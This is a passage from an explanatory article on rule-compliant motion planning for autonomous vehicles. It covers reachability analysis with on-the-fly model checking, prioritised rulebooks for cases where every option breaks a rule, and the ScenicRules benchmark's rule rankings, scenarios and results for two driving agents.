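*Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) made the method faster still by running the automaton while computing the regions. The program stops exploring from a region once that region breaks the rule. It also splits regions only by predicates that matter in the automaton's current state. In a give-way scenario, these changes reduced the computation time from 185 to 12 milliseconds. In 125 scenarios from recorded motorway traffic, three quarters of the computations took at most 70 milliseconds, and the slowest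 took 332. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same kind of regions to verify driving actions that a language model proposes.

### What the guarantee covers

Lercher and Althoff prove that their regions contain every drivable trajectory that satisfies the formula. The regions can also contain trajectories that are undrivable or violate the formula, so the planner still has to check its trajectory. If the planner doesn't find a compliant trajectory in time, the vehicle can fall back on a fail-safe trajectory computed earlier.

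All of this depends on predicting the other traffic. The experiments use a single predicted trajectory for each other vehicle. If B brakes unexpectedly, the gap between A and B may close, making the corridor that leads into it unsafe. MLSL's lane-change protocol avoids this problem only by assuming that all cars cooperate. Lercher and Althoff recommend single predictions for ordinary planning, and predictions that cover a set of possible movements for fail-safe trajectories. Such sets would rule out more of the road, so the ego vehicle would drive more cautiously.

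The guarantee also ends at the planning horizon, so a drive can break the rule even though every plan satisfies it. For example, suppose the vehicle on the ramp will enter the motorway in five seconds, and the ego vehicle plans three seconds ahead. Within the plan, ◇*main*(POV) is false, so the ego vehicle may move into the right lane after one second. By the time the entry falls within the horizon, a second later, the ego vehicle is already in the right lane, and the new plan also satisfies the rule.

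### When every option breaks a rule

Irani Liu and Althoff (2021) left open what to do when only a prohibited lane change can prevent a collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) discusses such a case, in which an obstacle blocks the lane, the ego vehicle is going too fast to stop in time, and a double solid line separates it from the free lane beside it.

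| Rule | Stay in the lane and hit the obstacle | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| □¬*collision* | false | true |
| □¬*crossing* | true | false |
| □¬*collision* ∧ □¬*crossing* | false | false |

No available drive satisfies the conjunction, so a planner that requires it finds no corridor, and a monitor returns the same verdict for a harmless crossing as for a crash.

Censi and colleagues, who developed self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, replace the conjunction with a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r assigns a drive x a number r(x), which is zero if the drive complies and grows with the severity of the violation. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if the following holds:

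For every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

x may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. With *collision* ranked above *crossing*, a drive that crosses the line is better than one that hits the obstacle. The double line still matters, because a drive that avoids the obstacle without crossing the line would be better than both. The order can also be partial. If neither of two rules ranks above the other, some drives are incomparable, and the manufacturer may choose between them.

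Ranking the rules differently can change which collision the planner chooses. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and drove slowly towards the ego vehicle. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because it had more room to brake there and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, the ego vehicle stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which reduced its liability but made the impact harder.

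The Munich planner uses a simpler form of this idea. It adds groups of rules to the product in order of priority, and when a group would leave no corridor, it uses the corridors it had before. Collision avoidance isn't part of the ranking, because the program removes collisions while it computes the regions. If every possible drive ends in a collision, then unlike a rulebook, it can't select the least harmful one.

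### Rules and rankings in ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses rulebooks to evaluate driving agents. It begins with a real example from Austin, where a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car and the car swerved into the next lane.

The benchmark has 19 rules. Most consist of an STL formula and a *violation score*, which works like robustness with the opposite sign and some refinements. Here are four of them:

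| Rule | Requirement | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions with vehicles | The ego vehicle's outline never overlaps another vehicle's | Kinetic energy that the vehicles lose |
| Drivable area | The outline always stays within the drivable area | Largest value of the area outside plus the squared distance from the drivable area |
| Speed limit | The speed is always below the limit | Square of the largest excess |
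| Lane keeping | The outline stays within the lane | Number of steps at which it doesn't |

The second row includes the distance because the area outside the road stops growing once the whole car has left. Without the distance, a car just beyond the kerb would score the same as one far out in a field.

Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups and rank those. Their baseline ranking, from most to least important, is safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, predictability for other road users, precautions, and then progress and passenger comfort.

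The *error value* is a single number that summarises which rules a drive breaks. It is the sum of the broken rules' weights, where each rule has the weight 2ᵐ and m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a rulebook with the weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, breaking the top rule adds 8 to the error value, while breaking the other three together adds 6. The error value does not reflect severity, so a light bump adds as much as a crash at full speed.

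### Abstract scenarios and two driving agents

The scenarios are programs in Scenic, the language that STADA uses to place vehicles. Each program describes a type of situation and gives ranges instead of fixed values, so every choice of values produces a different concrete scenario. In one program, the ego vehicle approaches a four-way intersection. One car turns right from the opposite side, another drives in from a side road, and a pedestrian crosses the street. The cars' target speeds lie between 6 and 11 m/s and the pedestrian's between 1 and 3 m/s.

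With up to three other road users, there are over a million combinations of manoeuvres and positions. Chang and colleagues reduced the number by choosing programs that differ as much as possible. For two other vehicles and a pedestrian, they described each program with seven entries, such as "ahead" or "turning left". They selected 100 of the 3,232 possible descriptions, and each remaining description differs from a selected one in at most two entries. They chose another 100 without pedestrians. They also added 27 near-accidents from Californian collision reports, which a language model translated into Scenic with some human correction.

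They tested two agents in the simulator MetaDrive. One is a rule-based planner that follows a given path with a simple feedback controller, and the other learned to drive by reinforcement learning. For each program, a search algorithm ran 30 simulations and used the results so far to look for worse ones. In the table, the error value is scaled so that 1 means that the agent broke every rule:

| Scenarios | Average error, rule-based | Average error, learned | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, learned |
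|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| Common, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The rule-based planner did better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents, perhaps because following a given path leaves it little room to react. The last two columns are less informative about safety, since a violation can be anything from a collision to an uncomfortable ride. The search deliberately looked for bad outcomes, so none of these numbers are failure rates for normal driving. Both agents are simple, and Chang and colleagues leave more advanced ones to future work.

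The same program can lead to quite different failures. In one program, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the ego vehicle's path. In one run, the ego vehicle hit it. In another, the ego vehicle swerved and avoided the collision, but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road. Each run broke three rules, so a simple count would rate them equally, but the baseline ranking treats the collision as far worse than the swerve.

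### Who decides the ranking

Any such order is open to challenge. Chang and colleagues mention a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Their own baseline ranks these two the other way round, and a passenger and an oncoming driver might well disagree about which order is right.

They compared their ranking with human judgements from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), in which 65 people with driving experience in North America watched pairs of simulated drives and chose the more reasonable one in each pair. The ranking agreed with the overall preference in 80.9% of pairs, close to the median annotator's 84.1%. But the drives took place in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The comparison also left out progress and comfort, so it can't settle the case of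 the puddle. And it measures what people prefer when they watch a video, which isn't necessarily what is safest.

Chang and colleagues reply that their order is only a reference, which users should adapt to the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance, and for a car with weak brakes, precautions become more important. When they chose the best order for each scenario, agreement rose from 81% to 86%, although some of this gain comes from choosing the orders with the same judgements used to test them. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the ego vehicle. The baseline ranked swerving suddenly to keep its distance above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

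The definition of a rule can matter as much as its rank. Requiring only the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, to be on the correct side of the road changed which drive was preferred in 69 pairs.

Censi and colleagues fix the rank of only one priority, human safety, which comes first. They argue that regulators, not engineers, should set the other important priorities, especially those about safety and liability, after a public debate. Manufacturers would then decide the remaining details. But a benchmark has to use some order before that debate is over, and if two companies each adapt the order to their own cars, their scores are no longer comparable.
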